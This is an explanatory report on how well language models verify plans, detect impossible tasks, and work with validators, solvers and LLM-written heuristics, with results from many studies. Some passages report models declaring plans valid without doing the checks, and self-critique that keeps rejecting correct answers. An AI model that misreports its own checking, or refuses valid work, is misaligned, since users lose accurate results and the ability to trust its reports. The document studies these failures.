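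GPT-5.6 Sol met the explicit requirements much more reliably than the unstated ones, so it may help to make the unstated ones explicit before planning. The model can list the needs it infers from the request, and the traveller can correct the list. Wheelchair access for the father then becomes a stated requirement for every hotel, station and museum on the route, and the traveller can cross out the Wi-Fi.

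## Can they check a plan and recognise an impossible task?

Checking a plan should be easier than writing one, because it needs no search. The rule-based checker in *SAGE* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, goes through the actions once. Classical planning, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time.

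Only a program that performs the checks has this advantage. A language model can write "the plan is valid" whether it has done all of the checks, some of them or none. If it tries to follow the plan, it has to keep track of the state, and one mistake can make its verdict wrong. It may also repeat the misreading of the task that caused an error in the plan.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that if a model mostly retrieves likely text, the computational difficulty of a task should hardly affect how well the model does it, so there is no reason to expect it to check plans better than it makes them. This is a good argument about quick verdicts, but it is weaker for a model that writes out the state after every action, because that model does the same computation as a plan-checking program, though less reliably.

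### A check, step by step

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. A model proposes four actions:

| Action | What it needs | Met? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | C on A, nothing on C, hand empty | yes | hand holds C; A and B clear |
| Put C on B | hand holds C, B clear | yes | C on B; A and C clear; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | yes | hand holds A; C on B |
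| Put A on B | hand holds A, B clear | **no** | none: C is on B |

The last action looks right because it matches the goal exactly. The mistake is in the second action, which breaks no rule when it happens. Putting C on the table instead would have made the plan valid. A checker will miss the problem if it only compares the last action with the goal, or if it doesn't keep track of where C went.

### Two kinds of mistake

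A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it approves an invalid plan and a *false rejection* when it rejects a valid one. Overall accuracy combines the two errors, so it can hide a high rate of either. If 90 of 100 plans are invalid, a checker that rejects every plan is 90% accurate, even though it wrongly rejects all 10 valid ones.

GPT-4 came close to this in early experiments. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had it write Blocksworld plans and then, in a separate request, check them. If the check failed, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, up to 15 times. Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to Mystery Blocksworld, the 24 game and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. The last column here gives the accuracy of a checker that always returns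 the more common verdict:

| Task | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected | Accuracy | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (2023) | 38 of 45 | 1 of 55 | 61% | 55% |
| 24 game | 320 of 3,071 | 213 of 1,029 | 87% | 75% |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 | 113 of 118 | 72% | 76% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 | 100 of 103 | 80% | 79% |

GPT-4 scored 80% on Mystery Blocksworld even though it rejected almost every valid plan. In the 2023 experiment it made the opposite error, accepting invalid plans. The figure from that experiment probably exaggerates its leniency, because it covers only the last plan of each run, and a run ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. It therefore omits the invalid plans that GPT-4 had correctly rejected earlier in the run. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 19%.

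The two kinds of mistake have different costs when a model keeps writing plans until it accepts one. Suppose each new plan is valid with probability v, and the checker accepts a share a of invalid plans and rejects a share r of valid ones. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

v(1 − r) / [v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a]

If 40% of the proposed plans are valid (v = 40%) and both error rates are 10%, 86% of the accepted plans are valid. Raising the false rejection rate to 50% lowers that figure to 77%, and the model needs more attempts. Raising the false acceptance rate to 50% instead lowers it to 55%, because each false acceptance ends the search with an invalid plan, while after a false rejection the model tries again.

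### When self-criticism made things worse

In three of Stechly and colleagues' four tasks, GPT-4 did worse with self-criticism than with a single attempt. Its score fell from 5% to 3% in the 24 game, from 16% to 2% in graph colouring and from 4% to 0% in Mystery Blocksworld. It kept rejecting correct answers, ran out of attempts and finished with a worse one. Its criticism was also often wrong. In graph colouring, it cited connections that didn't exist, and in the 24 game, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it as incorrect.

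Ordinary Blocksworld was the exception, with a rise from 40% to 55%. Some of that rise may have come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism. With a correct program as the checker, GPT-4 reached 87%, so bad checking prevented most of the possible gain.

### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got much better results with a more demanding prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025). The prompt gives the model the PDDL domain and tells it to find each action's preconditions, decide whether they hold, and write the resulting state. The model may not skip a step, and it must conclude that the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. A rejected plan and its criticism go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds.

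These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column replaces the model's check with a correct one, so the gap between the last two columns is roughly the cost of the model's checking errors:

| Tasks | One attempt | Self-critique | Correct checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
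| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (a robot, rooms and keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Even with perfect checking, the model solved only 38.8% of the harder Logistics tasks, because it rarely wrote a valid plan for the checker to accept. The gains varied even more on smaller benchmarks with 21 problems each, where the success rate rose from 5% to 91% in a satellite domain but only from 0% to 8% in Rovers.

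Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld tasks, and GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved slightly on Logistics but not on Blocksworld. All three are versions from October 2024 without reasoning training.

The researchers then tested the prompt with parts removed on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, where a first attempt succeeded about 56% of the time. The full prompt raised this to 79.5%. Removing the domain description lowered the result to 74.4%, and removing the three instructions as well lowered it to 64.0%. A prompt that only asked the model to evaluate the plan with step-by-step reasoning achieved 57.5%, almost no gain over the first attempt. That version used 3,400 model calls instead of 6,100. At two calls a round, the model must have accepted most plans on the first or second check.

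A majority vote among five checks raised the result to 84.6% but required 14,000 calls. False acceptances remained the main error, and false rejections were very rare.

The written checks aren't always sound even when the verdict is right. In one example printed in the paper, the model correctly approves an eight-action plan, but from the sixth action on, its notes list block 3 as both clear and not clear. The contradiction didn't affect the verdict because no later action involved that block. The plan's last two actions lift a block and put it back where it was, which is unnecessary but doesn't make the plan invalid.

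### Why the two results differ

The prompt explains part of the difference, but the studies used different models. The newer one also gave the planner 16 solved examples and stated the tasks in PDDL. Bohnet and colleagues partly separated these factors by running Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older study's checking templates and a single solved example. With tasks in English, self-critique barely helped (18.5% to 19.2%). It helped more when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning (20.3% to 29.7%), and much more when the tasks were in PDDL as well (39.2% to 65.0%).

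So a newer model wasn't enough by itself. The checks improved when the model had exact preconditions to compare against and had to work through the plan in writing. Ordinary project plans rarely come with a list of preconditions, so checks on them may not improve in the same way. Nobody in this exchange retested graph colouring or the 24 game, where self-criticism had made the results worse.

The detailed prompt may matter less for a reasoning model, because the model may already work through each action before giving a verdict, but there is little direct evidence on this. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 96.3% for GPT-5 at telling valid PlanBench plans from invalid ones, but GPT-5 only translated the plans into a formal language, and a program checked them.

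### A separate judge for household tasks

Three of the four models in a study from September 2025 were reasoning models. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, took 100 recordings of people carrying out chores in a simulated home. A judge model flagged actions that were unnecessary or missing, and a planner model revised the sequence, for up to five rounds. Low precision here means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed errors. The last two columns use the same model as judge and planner:

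| Judge | One pass: recall | One pass: precision | Several rounds: recall | Several rounds: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |

The abstract reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no judge achieved both. o4-mini reached 90% recall when checking DeepSeek R1's plans, but with only 80% precision. DeepSeek R1 reached 100% precision as a judge but missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, but even with 89% recall, it would have a 30% chance of missing at least one of three independent errors in a plan.

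The judges were good at spotting an irrelevant object, such as a remote control that someone picked up while cooking. They had more trouble when an object served two purposes or when someone picked it up long before using it. In one case, a person setting the table picked up a plate for a second time, and a judge wrongly removed that action.

Hariharan and colleagues also report that the judge stopped raising objections to 96.5% of the sequences within three rounds, but a plan that draws no more objections can still be wrong. Because the sequences came from people, the study doesn't test whether a model can find its own mistakes. Finding most of the errors took common sense about chores rather than tracking a long chain of preconditions.

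### Acting without looking

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested many of the popular ways to make a model plan more carefully. They used 50 tasks in five domains, including two new domains about hospital beds and computer servers. Ten tasks were impossible. Of the 40 solvable tasks, 35 need plans of 2 to 30 actions, the range given in the paper's conclusion. The other five, all in Logistics, need 39 to 63 actions.

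The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None is a reasoning model or comparable to the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers chose them because the methods they were testing predate reasoning models. Even GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved less than a tenth as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues. The results therefore apply to the methods and to older models, and do not show what AI can now do.

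Averaging over the four models gives this picture. In the first six rows the model wrote a complete plan, and in the last three it acted one step at a time:

| Method | Tokens per task | Solvable tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1,500 | 35% | 2 of 40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4,300 | 48% | 6 of 40 |
| Plan-and-Solve: sketch subgoals first | 2,900 | 45% | 1 of 40 |
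| Step-Back: list the rules first | 3,000 | 39% | 5 of 40 |
| Self-Refine: correct names and format | 7,100 | 34% | 6 of 40 |
| Tree of Thoughts: score partial plans | 32,300 | 28% | 2 of 40 |
| ReAct: reason, then act | 25,600 | 23% | 5 of 40 |
| Reflexion: also keep notes on errors | 28,700 | 21% | 5 of 40 |
| Critic: review each action first | 45,100 | 19% | 0 of 40 |

The most computationally demanding methods did no better than a direct request, and Tree of Thoughts did worse with three of the four models. The less demanding methods may have helped. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 57.5% to 77.5%, the best result in the study. But with only 40 solvable tasks, no difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

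Of the complete plans that failed, 89% contained an action whose preconditions weren't met at that point. Far fewer were executable but missed the goal.

A model that acts step by step can avoid this by checking the current state before it acts. The instructions recommended doing so when unsure, and warned that one impossible action would end the attempt. The models checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. They never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took at least one action.

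Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also prove that acting step by step need not be harder than planning in advance. A model can read the whole task with four queries, then write a complete plan and carry it out. Yet GPT-4o's best score fell from 77.5% when planning in advance to 40.0% when acting step by step. Failing to look can't fully explain the drop, because a model that plans in advance doesn't look either. The researchers think the models commit to individual actions before they have a whole plan.

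The critic, a second call to the same model to review every action, is the closest thing here to self-criticism. With it, 66% of attempts at solvable tasks still ended with an impossible action, compared with 67% without it. The critic had the same history as the acting model and couldn't query the state, so it had no new information for catching mistakes. Its rejections also used up steps, and 15% of attempts ran out of them.

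### Saying that no plan exists

Across all methods, the four models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so when they said a task was impossible, they were nearly always right.

Proving that no plan exists can require ruling out every alternative, but these tasks were impossible for simple reasons. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. In another, the goal was a tower of blocks that went round in a circle. More than half of the successes with complete plans came from one task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball because neither gripper was free. The models' failure therefore had little to do with the size of the search. They seem to have started planning without checking whether the goal was possible.

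Earlier models had hardly ever called any task impossible, and early reasoning training helped only a little. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks, each made impossible by one extra goal condition. It recognised 27% of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan for the rest. When the tasks used random names, it recognised 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

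Newer models do better, but it depends heavily on what makes the task impossible. Sun and colleagues turned 100 tool-using tasks into 400 impossible ones in four ways. These are the shares that each model refused:

| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Unavailable image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
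| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o caught 78% of the contradictions but recognised only 14 of 90 impossible tasks in the October 2026 study, possibly because two contradictory demands both appear in the request, while a model has to work out from the rules that a truck is missing. Missing information was harder for GPT-5 than any other kind of problem, perhaps because nothing in the text points to it.

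Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, focused on missing tools and tested more recent models. They removed tools that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all used when solving a task. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers judged 95% of a sample to be truly impossible. Each model had to decide before starting whether a task was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%.

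Going ahead wasn't always a mistake, however. In 91 of 100 cases that the researchers examined, the model gave the correct answer directly, without the missing tool. They suspect that it had memorised the answers. A model may also be able to do a simple task, such as a calculation, without a tool, in which case the task wasn't impossible.

Reasoning cut the share of wrongly continued tasks from 72.4% to 57.8% for a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest one, which tended to suggest workarounds instead of stopping. The share fell much further, to 2.6%, when the 122-billion-parameter model only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues think that listing the required steps before acting exposes the missing tool. A planner that stopped too often would also get a low figure, so the 2.6% means little without the pair's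 success rate on solvable tasks.

A refusal is more useful if it explains why the task is impossible, because the user can check the reason. A traveller can look up a missing flight in a minute, but can't easily check a bare statement that the trip can't be done. The travel benchmark by Qi and colleagues includes 267 impossible requests, and a model gets full marks on them only for giving the right reason, such as a flight that doesn't exist.

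## What do outside planners, solvers and validators add?

An outside program can take over the checking, the search or both, and leave the rest to the language model. It helps only if it takes over something the model does badly. A planner added little in SokoBench, for instance, because the corridors required counting rather than search. Researchers have tried four main ways of dividing the work: the model proposes plans for a validator to check, translates the request for a solver, writes a heuristic for a classical planner, or writes a program that handles every task in a domain.

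### Proposing plans until one passes

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model reads the task and writes a candidate plan.
2. The model or a script converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. A set of checkers, called critics, examines the plan. Hard critics test firm requirements, such as preconditions or a budget. Soft critics judge things like style, and can themselves be language models.
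4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the user gets it. Otherwise a controller combines the complaints into one message and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If the hard critics are correct, the loop never returns a plan that breaks a requirement they test, though it may return no plan. With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where it rarely wrote a valid plan for VAL to accept.

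Reasoning models make better proposers. Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview in this kind of loop in 2024, with 4 to 10 rounds depending on the task. The last two columns divide the total bill by the number of correct plans:

| Tasks | Alone | With a validator | Cost per correct plan, alone | Cost per correct plan, with a validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 larger Blocksworld tasks | 24% | 98% | $2.00 | $1.29 |
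| 55 Sokoban tasks | 13% | 44% | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| 50 graph-colouring tasks | 64% | 94% | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| 180 travel plans | 10% | 65% | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| 200 trips with ten cities | 4% | 16% | $16.41 | $17.27 |

The total bill rose two- to sixfold, but the cost per correct plan changed much less, and in Blocksworld it fell.

Some of the gain comes from having more attempts. If o1-preview had an independent 24% chance of solving a Blocksworld task on each attempt, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 85% of the time. Blind retries can't be expected to do better than that, because the figure drops if some tasks are harder than others. The loop reached 98%, so the error messages probably helped. In Sokoban, the same calculation gives 61% and the loop reached only 44%, so that result is no evidence that the messages helped.

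A cheap model in a loop can also beat an expensive model without one. On a set of calendar-scheduling tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% in up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary models with up to ten rounds of feedback from critics. GPT-4o's score on trip planning rose from 3% to 40%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 39% to 47%. On the hardest trips, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct out of 200. The critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, which a real traveller doesn't have. GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that worked equally well after small corrections, though it was given a precise description of the plan format and the available tools.

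The guarantee also does not always cover the task's goal. In the meeting tasks, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critics check only the plan's format and whether each meeting can take place. A plan to see one friend when five were available would therefore pass.

### Checking each action before a robot takes it

*SAGE* applies the same idea to household robots in a simulator. The model splits a chore into two to five subgoals and writes the actions for each. A rule-based checker of about 250 lines looks for rule violations, such as picking up an object before finding it. When it finds one, it reports the broken rule and the model rewrites that subgoal. If an action fails during execution, the model rewrites only the rest of the current subgoal.

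These local repairs bring the clearest gain. After an artificial failure on unfamiliar tasks, all the methods recovered every time, but SAGE needed 1.2 model calls on average, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 for methods that replan everything. Putting the checker in front of a model that writes its plan in one go raised the share of actions that the simulator accepted by 11 percentage points. The gains for methods that already had more structure were smaller and not statistically significant.

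In a blinded human evaluation of 72 runs, SAGE completed 53% of its tasks, compared with 40% for the one-shot method. SAGE used about seven times as many tokens. The checker added almost none of these because it calls no model, and it takes only a few microseconds per plan. The tests used small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so a strong reasoning model might gain less from SAGE.

SAGE guarantees less than VAL. Its rules check preconditions but not the goal, so a plan can pass every check and still leave the potato in the wrong place. On a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the checker removed redundant steps but didn't make the plans more likely to achieve their goals.

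### Translating the request for a solver

The model can also only describe the problem and leave the search to a conventional program. In LLM+P, a system from 2023, the model translated a plain-language task into a PDDL task file, and a classical planner found the plan. Someone still had to supply the PDDL domain file, which lists every action's preconditions and effects and is often harder to write than the task file.

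*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has the model write both files from a description of the setting, the names of the actions, the starting situation and the goal. A parser rejects any edit with a syntax error, and Fast Downward looks for a plan. A second model call compares the plan with the original description and points out steps that make no sense. The model can revise the files and repeat any of these steps, up to a limit of 50.

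The test set had 106 tasks from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps, and a simulator that the model couldn't see decided whether each plan worked. All of these results are for DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Method | Correct plan | Wrong plan | No plan | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 2 | 32,800 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan review | 73 | 28 | 5 | 15,100 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translation system | 48 | 19 | 39 | 44,000 |
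| Direct planning, step by step | 79 | 27 | – | 7,400 |

PDDLCoder solved 90% of the tasks, and direct planning solved 75%. Of the 16 extra tasks PDDLCoder solved, 14 were in one domain, Satellite. Each method ran only once per task. PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens because the files and plans were repeatedly fed back into the prompt. Direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task.

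Without the plan review, translation did slightly worse than direct planning. The planner worked correctly in both versions, so the review must have helped by catching mistakes in the translation.

A narrower language leaves less room for such mistakes. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, designed one for scheduling, called SDDL, with only seven kinds of statement. A small job looks like this:

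```
task("plastering", machine="crew1", duration=3)
task("painting", machine="crew2", duration=2)
before("plastering", "painting")
```

A compiler turns the last line into the constraint that painting starts no earlier than plastering ends, and creates all the variables that the solver needs. The alternative is to have the model write ordinary solver code, with many more details to get wrong. Sharma and Sharma compared both methods with direct scheduling on 300 problems from their SCHEDBench collection. These are the shares of valid schedules:

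| Model | Direct | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |

With SDDL, a 27-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-5.5. The very large gains for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are less informative, because those models probably did little reasoning when they scheduled directly.

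GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules no more often with solver code than without it, but the valid schedules it produced with solver code were much better. The median schedule it wrote directly was at least 37% worse than the best known, while the median with a solver matched the best known. The medians cover different problems because the two methods didn't solve the same ones.

If the solver finishes in time, its schedule is the best one for the problem as written. Sharma and Sharma also prove that their compiler preserves the meaning of an SDDL program. Neither guarantee covers the translation of the client's words into a program. Someone also has to build the language and the compiler, and SDDL works only for scheduling.

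### When the translation leaves something out

One of the PDDLCoder domains has a robot arm that moves coloured rings between pegs. Suppose a blue ring lies on top of a red one on the green peg, and the red ring has to go to the red peg. The model translates the "pick" action with three preconditions: the arm is at the peg, the ring is on the peg and the gripper is empty. It forgets that no other ring may lie on top. The planner then returns four actions:

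1. Move to the green peg.
2. Pick up the red ring.
3. Move to the red peg.
4. Place the red ring.

Every precondition in the file holds and the plan reaches the goal, but the robot can't pull the red ring through the blue one. A real solution takes eight actions, because the robot has to move the blue ring first. VAL would accept the four-action plan too, since it checks plans against the same faulty file. Asking for the shortest plan makes this worse, because the impossible plan is shorter than any real solution.

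The same thing happens in scheduling. If the model omits that tasks B and C in the earlier five-task project need the same person, the solver will return a ten-day schedule and prove that it is optimal. The proof is correct, but the real project takes twelve days.

*SemOPT* (2026) calls this a semantic error, meaning that the code runs and returns an answer, but to a different problem from the one in the request. A syntactic error shows up when the code crashes or the solver finds no solution. Leaving out a constraint can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed, so an omission is unlikely to produce an error message. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), the model repairs its PDDL using messages from the compiler and the solver. These messages help it fix crashes but don't indicate that a rule is missing.

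The PDDLCoder results show how common semantic errors are. Of the tasks for which the planner found a plan, this share of plans failed in the simulator:

| Model | Plans that failed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, without the plan review | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 82% |

A language model also converted each plan into the simulator's format, and this step may have caused a few of these failures, since about 2% of correct plans failed after it. The descriptions also left the model to infer a lot, including every precondition, so failure rates could be lower with more detailed descriptions.

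The scheduling results give only an upper limit on how often runs produced a wrong schedule. With SDDL, 55% of Qwen3.5-27B's runs gave a valid schedule, 16% failed outright, and the other 29% gave either a wrong schedule or none. With GPT-5.5 and ordinary solver code, that last figure was 42%.

The plan review worked because it compared the plan with the original request and ignored the PDDL. A person can do something similar by writing two or three plans that obviously shouldn't work, such as one that takes the lower ring first, and running them through the validator. If the validator accepts one, the PDDL description is missing a rule.

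### Writing a heuristic for a planner

Experts can write much better heuristics for one domain than the general-purpose ones that usually guide a planner's search, but this takes time. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave the job to language models:

1. The model receives the PDDL domain, a small and a large example task, and heuristics for two other domains. It writes a heuristic as a Python function.
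2. The researchers repeat the same request 25 times.
3. A planner tries each function on a set of training tasks, and the researchers keep the one that solves the most.
4. The planner uses that function for every new task in the domain, with no further calls to the model.

DeepSeek R1's Blocksworld heuristic, for example, adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block with two others above it contributes 5. The planner continues from the state with the lowest total.

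In a slow Python planner written for teaching, R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks, while FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic, solved 243. The best standard heuristic in Fast Downward, a far faster planner, solved 324. In the Spanner domain, R1's heuristic solved 70 of 90 tasks, and no standard heuristic solved more than 30. R1's heuristic assigns each spanner to only one nut and adds a large penalty if a nut is left without one, so the planner avoids leaving spanners behind. In the Floortile domain, R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and FF solved 10.

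Generating all 200 of R1's functions cost about $6, or 77 cents per domain. Running them on the training tasks takes much more computing time, about 206 processor-hours per domain according to later work by the same team.

The planner can return only valid plans, because it applies the real preconditions and effects and uses the heuristic only to order the search. A bad heuristic only slows the search. With unlimited time and memory, the planner would still find a plan whenever one exists. The plan may be longer than necessary, since these heuristics, unlike LeanPlan's, needn't be admissible.

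R1 alone solved 44% of the tasks in the 360-task comparison, and its heuristics solved 52% of the tasks Corrêa and colleagues used to test them. The two sets covered the same eight domains with tasks of similar sizes, but the tasks weren't identical, so only large differences mean much. The difference varied a lot by domain. In Transport, R1 solved 36% alone and 66% by writing a heuristic, while in Childsnack it solved 73% alone and only 24% with a heuristic, probably for the same reason that LAMA trailed the reasoning models there.

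### Heuristics for plans made of smaller plans

In hierarchical planning, the domain also contains recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. "Deliver the package" might become "fetch it, drive, unload", and the planner keeps choosing recipes until only basic actions remain. A heuristic then has to account for both the unfinished tasks and the state when estimating how much work is left.

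In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) tested heuristics generated by nine models in a hierarchical planner, using 180 tasks from seven domains. The planner solved the most tasks with heuristics from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 148 with each. It solved 132 and 130 with two standard heuristics. PANDA, the leading hierarchical planner, solved 153.

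The total of 148 is somewhat inflated because it counts a task as solved if any of three search methods solved it. When the researchers chose one model and one search method per domain in advance, the total was 143. That figure still uses whichever of the model's heuristics worked best on each task, so a user would have to run several of them to match it.

Many of the programs also failed for reasons unrelated to planning. Of 928 heuristics, 365 failed a basic check before the search began, most because they expected an argument that the planner doesn't supply at that point. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains they attempted. An error message and a second try might have fixed many of these failures, but the researchers chose not to adjust the prompt after seeing the results.

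### Writing a program for a whole class of tasks

With a good enough heuristic, a planner doesn't need to search. It can use *hill climbing*, which means repeatedly moving to any next state with a lower estimate until it reaches the goal. The method gets stuck if no next state has a lower estimate. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics that avoid this.

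They call a heuristic *direct* if every non-goal state that hill climbing could reach has a next state with a strictly lower estimate. The estimate then falls with every step, so the planner never visits a state twice. Since the number of states is finite, hill climbing must end at a goal.

After the model writes a heuristic, a program follows every improving path in the training tasks. If it finds a state where no next state has a lower estimate, it stops and shows the model that state and the heuristic's estimates for it and all the next states. The model then writes a new version, up to ten times.

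One repair in Blocksworld involved two stacks, block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, with the goal of swapping the upper blocks. The model's original heuristic gave the starting state an estimate of 4. Lifting either upper block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic counted the block's covered destination only after the lift, so hill climbing could not make a first move. The repaired version adds 2 from the start because each upper block is in the other's way, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5 after the first lift.

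The finished programs solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks within five minutes each. The 2025 study's method, which takes the best of 25 heuristics, solved 573 with the same model, even though it used a full search. The new method needed only 3.4 programs per domain on average, and about 11 minutes to test them. The specific feedback seems to have been essential, since hill climbing solved only 412 tasks when the researchers told the model just which task had failed and how much searching the planner had done.

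As with any heuristic, every plan that the program returns is valid. The guarantee that hill climbing won't get stuck is weaker, because the researchers checked it only on the training tasks, and a task passed if the checker found no problem in 30 seconds. Still, hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 runs on the test tasks, and the other failed runs all ran out of time.

Pereira and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro without the planner, but the 360-task comparison again gives a rough idea of how it would do. The model solved 68% of those tasks unaided, and its programs solved 69% of the test tasks in the same eight domains. Writing a program therefore doesn't seem to have let the model solve many more tasks. The advantages are that a few calls are enough for a whole domain and that a failure gives no plan instead of a wrong one. Saving calls doesn't matter when there is only one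 task to plan.

In some domains, a model can write a program that follows a simple rule to build the plan directly, without estimates. Corrêa and colleagues point out that this isn't possible everywhere, since nobody knows a simple and efficient strategy for Sokoban.

### Should a model ever plan by itself?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, and should only supply ideas and knowledge for other programs to test. They also opposed using models only to translate problems into a solver's language. A solver can handle only what that language can express, and its search may take too long. It is usually easier to add another critic, such as a program that checks whether an itinerary has varied attractions, than to build that preference into a planner.

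Part of their case is out of date, because a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem. They had argued that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be doing real reasoning. Without tools, the best reasoning models now solve about as many competition-style tasks as good classical planners. The same research group had already described o1 as an approximate reasoner in 2024, but still recommended a validator.

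That recommendation holds whether or not models can plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed almost a third of the tasks in the 360-task comparison. When a correct validator already exists, running it takes almost no resources, so there is no good reason to skip it.

The case for outside search is weaker, and the results above are mixed. GPT-5.5 found valid schedules as often alone as with solver code, and DeepSeek v4 Flash did better alone than with either earlier translation system. Translation also adds a way to fail. But solvers produced much shorter schedules, and PDDLCoder still worked on tasks too large for direct planning.

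Most of these comparisons are biased towards the hybrid, because it usually got more attempts, more tokens or both. A fairer comparison would test a single strong reasoning model at high effort on the same plain-language tasks, with and without each kind of help, and give every version the same budget. An independent simulator would have to check the plans, since a validator that uses the model's own translation of the task would miss anything the translation left out.

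There would be little reason to build translators and solvers for everyday use if the model alone solved as many tasks as the hybrids, including large ones in unfamiliar domains, and its wrong plans became rare. The case for unaided planning would also be stronger if the same model left out requirements more often when translating than when planning. The case for hybrids would be stronger if wrong plans stayed common across model generations while translation errors became rare, or if the model alone kept producing valid but wasteful plans. The comparison should also include the effort of writing the checkers, which is easier to justify for a delivery firm that can reuse them on thousands of routes than for a family planning one holiday.

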